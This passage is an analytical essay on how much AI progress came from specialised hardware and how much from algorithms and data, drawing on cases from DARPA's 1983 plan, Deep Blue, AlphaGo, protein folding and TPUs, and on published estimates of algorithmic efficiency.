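The American government answered in 1983 with a program of its own. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes computing power as the "key limiting factor" on AI at the time, and reports that DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the program over ten years. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a vehicle that drives itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, and estimated the computing speed each would require.

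| Task | Instructions per second | What DARPA expected |
|---|---|---|
| Vision for the vehicle | 10–100 billion | Recognizing roads, obstacles and landmarks at up to 60 km/h |
| Vision, long-range goal | 1 trillion | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 |
| Speech in a cockpit | 40 million | 100 words from a known pilot by 1986 |
| Speech in a quieter room | 20 billion | 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992 |
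| Understanding written and typed language | 1 billion | Discussing plans with several users by 1993 |
| Battle management | 10 billion | Applying 20,000 expert rules |

The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 executed 30 to 40 million instructions a second. DARPA needed faster ones, and planned to build them with 1,000 processors and with specialized units for signals and for logic. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

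DARPA reached its figures for vision by scaling up from laboratory experiments. One university robot needed 15 minutes of computing to analyse the scene before each metre it moved down a corridor. At a walking pace it would have needed to compute about 1,000 times as fast, and at 60 km/h about 15,000 times. If its computer ran at 1 MIPS, as machines in AI laboratories usually did, 60 km/h would take 15 billion instructions a second, near the bottom of DARPA's range. (The arithmetic elsewhere is less careful. The plan gives the gap between 100 million operations a second and a trillion as a factor of 10⁶, when it is 10⁴.)

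This calculation holds only if the corridor program would work outdoors when run faster. DARPA did not quite believe that it would. It described vision research as "severely constrained by lack of adequate computing hardware", but it also wanted new techniques for handling shadows and partly hidden objects, and it blamed past failures in speech on poor knowledge of phonetics as well as on slow machines. Even so, it set dates for the abilities as though the missing techniques would be developed on the same schedule as the processors.

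Some of the processors were built. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, whose first version in the mid-1980s had 65,536 very simple processors. In June 1993 a later version with 1,024 more powerful processors topped the first list of the world's 500 fastest computers, at about 60 billion FLOP per second. The test vehicle was less successful. By 1987 it could follow a road at about 20 km/h and had crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at 3 km/h. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, cut funding for AI. According to *Strategic Computing Initiative*, he wanted the agency to "surf" on promising technologies rather than "dog paddle", and he did not think AI was "the next wave".

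The methods that eventually worked needed far less speed than DARPA had estimated for speech, but about as much as it had estimated for vision. Dragon's NaturallySpeaking took dictation in 1997 with a hundredth of the speed in the table, though each user had to train it first. AlexNet needs 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture, so handling 30 pictures a second takes 42 billion operations a second, well inside DARPA's range for the vehicle. The agreement on vision is partly luck, since DARPA had never considered such a program and left systems that learn from experience to "future extensions".

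Later hardware also allows a clear test of whether meeting DARPA's long-range target was enough for computer vision. By 2008, a $199 graphics card performed a trillion floating-point operations per second on 110 watts and fitted easily into the space DARPA had allowed. Yet the best entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest still failed on more than a quarter of the pictures.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

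IBM built the computer Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion, and in May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Its method was already decades old. A program using it looks at every legal move, every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on for a fixed number of turns. It then scores each final position, mainly by counting the pieces, and works backwards to find the move that leads to the best score it can force.

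Chess programmers had good evidence that faster computers would make their programs stronger. In the late 1970s a program from Northwestern University played at the level of an average club player. After its programmers moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament against much stronger players. Later measurements showed that looking one turn further ahead added 200 to 300 points to a program's rating, enough to win about four games in five against the earlier version.

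*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the chips' designer, attributes most of Deep Blue's speed to its 480 special chips. An ordinary processor needed up to 40,000 instructions to deal with one position. Each chip did so in about ten clock cycles, because it had separate circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and controlling the search, all working at the same time. It examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Coordinating the chips used up much of their total capacity, but the whole machine still averaged 200 million positions a second. That was equivalent to 8 trillion ordinary instructions a second, as many as 40,000 home computers of the kind that ran NaturallySpeaking could execute.

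The chips worked with 30 ordinary processors. In a search twelve turns deep, one processor explored the first four turns, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 then explored the next four, and the chips explored the last four. The software on the processors examined less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the depth, so the team could change how the program searched without making new chips.

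An algorithm called *alpha-beta pruning* sped up Deep Blue's search far more than the chips did. It stops examining a move as soon as it finds one good reply to it. If a move lets the opponent take the queen for nothing, the program doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies. Deep Blue examined about 40 billion positions before each move, which took around three minutes. Hsu calculates that alpha-beta pruning could make such a search up to 40 billion times faster. Without it, the same search would have taken up to 250,000 years.

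Speed alone was also not enough. Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue in 1996. The match was level after four games, but by then he had found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu writes. For the rematch, he redesigned the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible, with weights that the team could adjust between games. The designers put "Chip speed is secondary" on their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but they spent the time on chess knowledge.

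Deep Blue needed its specialized hardware in 1997, but the hardware alone was not enough. No single general-purpose computer of that year could have run its search at the same speed. The need for this hardware was specific to Deep Blue's way of playing, since better chess programs later reached the same level on much slower machines.

### The right date for Go

Ten years after the match, Hsu made a similar hardware claim about Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points and try to surround territory. The best programs of 2007 could not beat good amateurs, and the leading Go programmers thought brute force was hopeless. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Hsu predicted that brute force could produce a machine at world-champion level within ten years.

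One of the two obstacles Hsu addressed was the number of moves in Go, about 200 in a typical position compared with 38 in chess. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of choices to roughly its square root, or about 6 for chess. A newer technique lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if the program is still winning. Hsu thought that the two together would reduce the choices to the fourth root, or about 4 for Go, so a Go program that used both would face a smaller search tree than Deep Blue had.

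The other obstacle was scoring the final positions. A player can't just count stones in Go, because some of them are doomed, and finding out which ones takes another search. Hsu estimated that with clever reuse of earlier results, scoring one position would mean examining between 1,000 and a million others, so in the worst case the machine would have to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Better manufacturing and design would make one chip 100 times as fast as the entire Deep Blue machine, using 480 such chips would add another factor of 100, and ten years of progress would add a third factor of 100. That came to more than 100 trillion positions a second, though his "gut feeling" was that one trillion would be enough.

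In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Hsu was right about the date, but AlphaGo did not win by the method he had proposed.

Go programmers had already found a way to avoid scoring positions with hand-written rules. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, published before AlphaGo appeared, explained that their programs played the game to the end many times with random moves and counted how often each side won. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. Programs using it reached the level of strong amateurs.

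Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, added two kinds of neural network to tree search. They trained a *policy network* on 30 million positions from games on an internet server until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. They used 30 million new positions, each from a different game played by the improved copy, to train a *value network* to estimate who would win. During play, the policy network guided the search toward promising moves. The program scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

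The networks had learned much of what Hsu wanted to calculate. Without any search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games before every move. In an earlier match, against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. If both machines spent about the same time on each move, AlphaGo examined at most 100,000 positions a second, at least ten million times fewer than the lower of Hsu's two figures.

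AlphaGo still needed a lot of hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and training had taken about a month on 50 GPUs. The extra machines made it stronger, and it won 77% of its games against a version running on a single computer. But even the single-computer version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. By early 2017, an improved AlphaGo running on one machine with four of Google's own AI chips had won 60 games in a row against professionals online.

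Hsu's forecast was right about the date but wrong about the cause. Google Research's *AlphaGo* goes further and states that brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go". The match does not establish that. Hsu proposed heavy pruning rather than a search of every possible game, and nobody built his machine, so we don't know how well it would have played. But he had much weaker evidence for Go than for chess. No slow brute-force Go program was improving steadily with each additional turn of search, and his scoring method depended on savings he called "conceivable".

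### Computing how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids easily, but measuring the shape may take months or years in a laboratory. In December 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to tackle protein folding with a computer called Blue Gene. In the press release, which Germain (2005) reproduces, IBM promised more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, a thousand times the power of Deep Blue.

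IBM planned to simulate the physics of protein folding. A *molecular dynamics* program calculates the force between every pair of atoms in the protein and the surrounding water, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step has to be about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A simulation of 100 microseconds, a tenth of the time many proteins take to fold, therefore needs 10¹¹ steps. With 32,000 atoms there are about 10⁹ pairs, and if each takes 1,000 operations per step, the total is 10²³ operations. TechGlimpse's *IBM's Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* gives the resulting estimate of three years on the promised machine.

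The first computer in the series was BlueGene/L, the machine in dynomight's calculation about GPT-2. Germain and Feller reported that it could simulate 50 nanoseconds a day for a protein in a membrane. At that rate, simulating a millisecond would have taken 55 years. BlueGene/L was a great success as a general supercomputer, but it was too slow to follow the folding of typical proteins.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a more specialized computer, Anton, whose chips had circuits designed specifically for calculating forces between atoms. According to Shaw (2009), Anton had simulated 1,031 microseconds of one small protein's motion. The previous published record was 10 microseconds, on a cluster of ordinary computers, and the longest published simulation on BlueGene/L was 2 microseconds. Longer simulations mattered because many proteins need milliseconds to fold,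 while supercomputers could take months to simulate tens of microseconds (*Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle*, Chemical & Engineering News, 2012).

In 2011 the laboratory used Anton to fold twelve small proteins from loose chains. Most ended up within a few ångströms of the shapes found by experiment (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). So the simulated physics was accurate enough for these proteins, and speed had been the obstacle. But most proteins are larger and fold more slowly than these twelve, which all had 80 amino acids or fewer.

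AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in an international prediction contest in 2020, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein gets there. Its main clue comes from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too, so comparing the same protein across many species suggests which parts lie close together. A neural network learned to turn these patterns into positions in space. In the contest, its typical error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

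Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. In principle, BlueGene/L could have done this in about four months at its 2005 speed, and the machine IBM promised in 1999 could have done it in five weeks. IBM therefore sought about the right amount of computing power to solve the problem of protein shapes, but planned to use it for a different calculation.

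AlphaFold also depended on some 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured and deposited in a public collection, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. At $100,000 each, a common estimate, measuring them again would cost $17 billion, far more than any of these computers. The network may not have needed them all, since a group that rebuilt AlphaFold found that 10,000 structures gave nearly the same accuracy. The data bank held that many by about 2000, but researchers then would still have lacked most of the gene sequences that reveal the evolutionary clues, as well as the design of the network.

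AlphaFold and Blue Gene had different goals, so comparing them directly is a little unfair to IBM. In *Blue Gene*, Allen, Almasi and colleagues wanted to understand how proteins fold, and AlphaFold shows very little about that. It normally predicts a single static structure, although proteins change shape as they work. Researchers who want to know how a drug binds to a protein, or how long it stays bound, still simulate the motion, and D. E. Shaw Research finished a third Anton computer for such simulations in 2021. Learned methods have started to address this problem too. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates the range of shapes a protein is likely to take, though not the order in which it moves through them. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion.

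### Chips modelled on the brain

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology made a more general case for special hardware in a 1990 paper, "Neuromorphic Electronic Systems". He estimated that the brain uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, ten million times less than the best digital technology he could foresee. He thought digital designers wasted most of the energy by using transistors only as switches, since multiplying two numbers then takes a great many of them. An *analog* circuit can calculate directly with physical effects, because a transistor carrying a very small current follows an exponential law and currents that meet in a wire add up.

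Mead and his student Misha Mahowald demonstrated the idea with a silicon retina. Each point on the chip had a light sensor, and a grid of resistors connected neighbouring points. The voltage on the grid settled at a level representing the average brightness of the surrounding area, and each point output the difference between its own brightness and this average. Moravec's PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do this operation, which the chip did continuously with hardly any power. Analog parts vary from one to the next, so Mead expected that large systems would have to adjust themselves as the brain does.

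*Event cameras* are commercial descendants of the silicon retina. Each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so a still scene produces almost no data and a fast movement shows up within microseconds. Sony sells such sensors for industrial use.

Brain-like processors have had less influence. Designers of most of the large ones abandoned Mead's analog circuits and kept only the idea of artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses. IBM's TrueNorth of 2014 had a million such neurons and ran on 70 milliwatts. In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts, to Sandia National Laboratories. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Hala Point's chip, and early results suggested up to three times the speed of a comparable transformer on a small GPU for half the energy. That saving is useful but far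 short of a factor of ten million, and none of the leading AI models of 2026 runs on such hardware.

The slow-run test helps explain why. Researchers have simulated networks of pulsing neurons on ordinary computers for decades. If these networks could do something that other programs could not, a simulation would have revealed it, however slowly it ran. No simulation has done so for any major AI task. Pulses also make training harder, because backpropagation relies on small, smooth changes and a neuron either fires or doesn't. Mead's remaining argument is about energy. Lower energy use could matter a great deal for a hearing aid or a small drone, and the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is still evidence that much more efficient hardware is possible.

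### The special chips that succeeded

Even if purpose-built machines usually disappoint, there are major exceptions, and the AI industry now depends on them. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in 2015, does little except multiply grids of numbers. Later versions trained AlphaFold. Nvidia's current data-centre chips also devote much of their area to multiplying these grids.

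The first TPU arranged 65,536 small multipliers in a square and passed numbers from each one to the next, so it had to access memory less often. Engineers call this design a *systolic array*. DARPA had proposed the same design in 1983 for processing radar, sonar and images, and hoped it would reach a trillion operations a second by the end of the decade, while the first TPU performed 92 trillion a second. The idea was more than thirty years old when it became central to AI.

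Neural networks had already reduced errors in Google's voice search by 2013. That year, the company's engineers calculated that if people spoke to their phones for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech recognition. They designed the TPU to avoid that expense. Their claim about hardware concerned the cost of running a program that already worked.

Deep Blue and Anton both had an advantage because brute-force chess and molecular dynamics already worked on ordinary computers, and people could measure how much the results improved with speed. Nobody had a slow program that translated well by logical inference or drove across country by expert rules. The difference is easy to miss because the corridor robot did work, if slowly, but its task was easier than the one DARPA wanted to speed up.

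Whether a method "already worked" is a matter of degree, though. No one in 2013 had seen a neural network write a computer program or hold a long conversation, even slowly. Those abilities appeared when companies trained far larger networks, which they could afford partly because of chips like the TPU. A specialized machine can therefore lead to new abilities if the method keeps improving with more computation. Chess programs and neural networks had both improved this way over a wide range of computation before anyone designed chips for them.

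The TPU is less specialized than Deep Blue's chips, which could only play chess. Google designed the TPU before the transformer existed, but later TPUs could run transformers very well because transformers, like earlier neural networks, consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers. Some companies are now giving up this flexibility for more speed. In February 2026, the start-up Taalas announced a chip with the 8 billion parameters of a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. It produces about 17,000 word-pieces a second for one user, but a customer who wants a different model has to buy a different chip.

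## Measuring how much came from hardware and how much from algorithms

Later chess programs play better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) uses such programs to measure how much of Deep Blue's special hardware a better method would have replaced. A *hardware overhang* is the situation a sufficiency claim describes, in which the computers are good enough but the programs use them badly.

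### Modern chess programs on old computers

Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs that scored positions by hand-written rules instead of a neural network. He limited how many positions it could examine on a modern computer, and had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. He then used processor benchmarks to work out which year's computers could have examined that many positions. He estimated that Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 points at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), and a 1994 home computer ran at about 70 MIPS.

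Hippke repeated the experiment a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish speeds that people had measured on old machines. This moved his estimate of when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's rating on a home computer from 1994 to 1997. Commercial programs did not play that well on home computers until about 2006, so the better methods gave about as much improvement as ten years of hardware progress. His figures imply that Stockfish needs to examine about 80,000 positions per move to reach that rating, one for every 500,000 that Deep Blue examined.

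Both versions gave Stockfish more memory than a typical computer of the 1990s had. They also leave out the work of finding Stockfish's methods. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which a programmer with a 1997 computer could not have done nearly as quickly.

The opposite experiment runs an old program on new hardware. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked for both experiments and offered prizes of up to $10,000 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish, so he could not tell how much worse it was. He then compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one, while a good home computer became only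 8 times faster over those eight years.

Running the old version 8 times faster raised its rating by 189 points. The total gap between the versions was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so faster computers account for either 50% or 30% of the improvement. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

The answer also depends on the level of play. Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to study Fritz, the program that won the computer world championship in 1995. Modern methods would have made it possible to win that championship with about 50 times less computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware looks much more important. Algorithms look more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old program could hardly reach it at any speed.

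### A 1989 digit reader with later methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar experiment on a program that learns. He rebuilt the neural network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank some from a newer collection. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

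Karpathy then added later methods without enlarging the network. He changed how the program measured its errors during training and how it adjusted its parameters. He also shifted the training pictures by a pixel to create new ones, and used dropout and the simple units that had helped AlexNet. In a separate trial, he trained the network with the old method on seven times as many pictures.

| Method | Training pictures | Mistakes |
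|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| 1989 | 50,000 | 54 |
| Later methods | 7,291 | 32 |
| Later methods | 50,000 | 24 |

The later methods alone removed about 60% of the mistakes, and the computers of 1989 were powerful enough to use these methods. Training on the Sun workstation would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three, and the finished network would have run as fast as the original.

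The share of the improvement that comes from data depends on the order in which we count. Adding pictures to the old method removes 28 mistakes, but adding them after the later methods removes only 8, so data accounts for either 48% or 14% of the 58 mistakes removed in total. The extra pictures also required more computation. Karpathy went through the pictures 100 times, which took 30 times as much training as in 1989, or about three months on the Sun workstation.

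After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A small transformer adapted for images did worse than the 1989 design, and several other inventions help only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

### Effective compute

Experiments like these are rare, so most estimates of how much hardware and algorithms each contributed rely on accounting. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A laboratory that adopts the method can do with its existing chips what would previously have required three times as many. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

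*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives current growth rates. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Over two years, physical compute grows about 14-fold and efficiency 9-fold, so effective compute grows about 127-fold.

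The factors multiply, so researchers compare their logarithms, which can be added. By this measure, algorithms account for 45% of the growth, higher spending for 38% and better chips for only 17%, so much of what people call hardware progress in AI comes from buying more hardware.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt to separate the two contributions. Grace usually took the total improvement at a task and subtracted what faster computers had probably contributed. She found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. Hardware accounted for roughly half the progress in both games. The record for factoring large numbers had grown by 5.5 digits a year while computers became 10,000 times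 faster, but Grace could not determine how much of that growth came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because people write about problems where progress has been fast and measure what is easy to measure. For the same reason, Grace trusted results from competitions planned in advance more than stories told afterwards.

### Estimates for language models

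*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate for language models. They collected more than 200 results that models had achieved on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They then fitted a formula in which prediction errors shrink as models get more parameters and training text, and both become more useful at a steady rate every year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14), a nearly threefold gain each year and a 22,000-fold gain over roughly a decade. Physical compute grew about ten-million-fold in that time, so algorithms account for about 38% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

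*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so the researchers had to put scores from different tests on one scale. They gave each model a number for ability and each test a number for difficulty. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. After fitting these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, they could look for later models that reached the same ability with less training compute. A single number is a crude description of ability, since some companies' models are better at programming and others at interpreting pictures.

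Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, compares these results with two more from 2025, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The table adds Ho's own best guess, which, unlike the others, tries to cover all stages of training.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
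| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The range for the 2024 estimate is wider here than in the original paper because Ho recalculated it with newer data. Whitfill has also raised a more basic objection, which is that the 2024 formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can fail to separate the effects of compute and methods, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

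Simpler calculations that compare models released at different dates can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, algorithms would become five times more efficient every month, or 244 million times more efficient every year. Different methods agree on a gain of several times a year, so the evidence supports that much, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the gain is threefold or tenfold.

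### Gains that grow with scale

None of these estimates identifies the inventions that saved the computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for them by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. They tested:

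- the formula that each unit applies to its input
- the way the network represents word order
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range
- the schedule that makes parameters change faster or slower as training proceeds
- the optimizer, the rule for changing the parameters.

Most of the improvements each cut compute by less than half. The researchers also compared the transformer with a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word-piece at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

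Other studies suggest further gains of about 3 times from better data, 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into word-pieces, and 2 times from *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each word-piece. Even with these, the total gain stays below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of increasing size on web text, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Putting the 2017 versions of four parts back into the transformer barely changed how quickly it improved with more compute. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM changed this a great deal. If *C* is the training compute in FLOP, the prediction error above an unavoidable minimum was about

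74.9 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁹ for the transformer with 2017 parts, and

39.7 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM.

Setting the two equal shows how much compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer. When the transformer uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needs about 14 times as much, rising to 62 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 280 times at 10²⁰, and about 1,300 times at 10²². Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 4.5.

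Suppose a laboratory trains a transformer with 10¹⁸ FLOP and later trains another with 10²⁰, using the same method. Physical compute has grown 100-fold. The transformer's algorithmic efficiency relative to the LSTM has also grown, from 62 times to 280 times, so effective compute has grown about 450-fold. The usual accounting would attribute a quarter of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, to algorithms, even though the method did not change. The extra gain requires both the transformer and the larger computer, since an LSTM with 100 times the compute would not have produced it.

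The benefit of changing how a compute budget is divided between a larger network and more training text also depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the network. With 100 times the compute, their formula makes the network about 29 times larger but the text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the benefit of the switch, without training any models. In their calculation, the two recipes perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one's advantage grows as compute increases.

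At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their compute budget for a notable model of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer that followed Kaplan's recipe contributed a factor of 352, and switching to the Chinchilla recipe contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

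This estimate extrapolates to budgets tens of thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and a less careful way of varying it gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case. Few people have studied how best to train LSTMs at different sizes, so better settings might narrow the gap. It is also unclear which companies followed Kaplan's recipe.

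The 88% may even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

These results also make the comparison with hardware depend on scale. A decade of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, makes computation about 32 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from algorithms over a similar period at perhaps 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone who trains small models may therefore have gained more from chips than from algorithms, while the largest companies saw gains of thousands of times from algorithms because they could afford to use them at scale.

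### The bitter lesson and the data-set explanation

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can exploit growing computation, above all search and learning, work best in the long run. Sutton is a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which programs learn by trial and error. He considers the lesson bitter because researchers keep building their own knowledge of chess or speech into their programs, which helps at first but later holds them back.

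Hippke summarised Sutton's essay as meaning that computation matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. His own chess results refute that summary, since better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of hundreds. But Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and the measurements mostly support it. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from a design that makes better use of additional compute. Hand-written chess knowledge also did best where compute was scarce. On a 1990s home computer, Stockfish 8, which relies on such knowledge, needed half as much compute as the neural network program Leela Chess Zero to reach the same level. On modern machines, neural networks can beat programs like Stockfish 8, and Stockfish has used one since version 12.

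The lesson is harder to apply in advance, because choosing a method that will make good use of more computation may require a lot of computation. Karpathy's small transformer performed worse than a design from 1989, so a researcher who could run only experiments of that size would have had good reason to reject transformers.

Wissner-Gross's rival summary is that breakthroughs come sooner after new data sets than after new algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), is the most direct test of how much data matters. They trained small models using different combinations of published language-model recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each from several periods between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved results as much as using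 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times. Switching both was equivalent to 15 times the compute, or about 1.57 times per year, much less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

Gundlach and colleagues could not have found this effect because they held the data constant, measuring how well each model predicted the same kind of text it had trained on. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) explains why data matters so much in comparisons that use test scores. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba's later Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests. Estimates based on scores count the resulting improvement as algorithmic. Better data could also explain why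 models kept improving in 2025, which scale alone cannot explain because training compute grew little.

However, Patel and Han's result supports Wissner-Gross only in part. The newest data set in their experiment is mostly a better selection from the same web pages that others had used, and a new algorithm, a trained program, made the selection. The Pile, a more varied collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text on their questions. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They think the main achievement of the newer recipes was to keep very large training runs from failing, which an experiment on small models does not measure.

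Some training data comes from other models, which took computation to train. *Distillation*, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency if we count only the small model, but it omits the compute used to train the teacher. Today's synthetic training text often comes from larger models too, so crediting the resulting gains to data leaves out the hardware that produced the text.

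Neither summary describes the whole record. Sutton's explains why the transformer overtook the LSTM but omits ImageNet, which AlexNet needed as much as it needed graphics cards. Wissner-Gross's accounts for the timing of AlexNet, but it doesn't explain why a transformer learns so much more than an LSTM from the same text.

### What a share of the credit can tell a forecaster

If each input multiplied the result by a fixed amount, a forecaster could work directly from growth rates, without using the shares. With the figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute would still grow by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year if companies stopped increasing their spending. The shares can also mislead, because an input with a small share can still be essential. Better chips account for only 17% of the growth, but without them the same computation would cost 58 times as much after ten years.

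When one input makes another more valuable, the shares also depend on the order of counting, as they did for the digit reader. Suppose we move from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10²⁰. On a logarithmic scale, the new design gets 40% of the credit if we count it before the added compute, and 55% if we count it after. Both calculations are correct, and further measurement could not settle which one to use.

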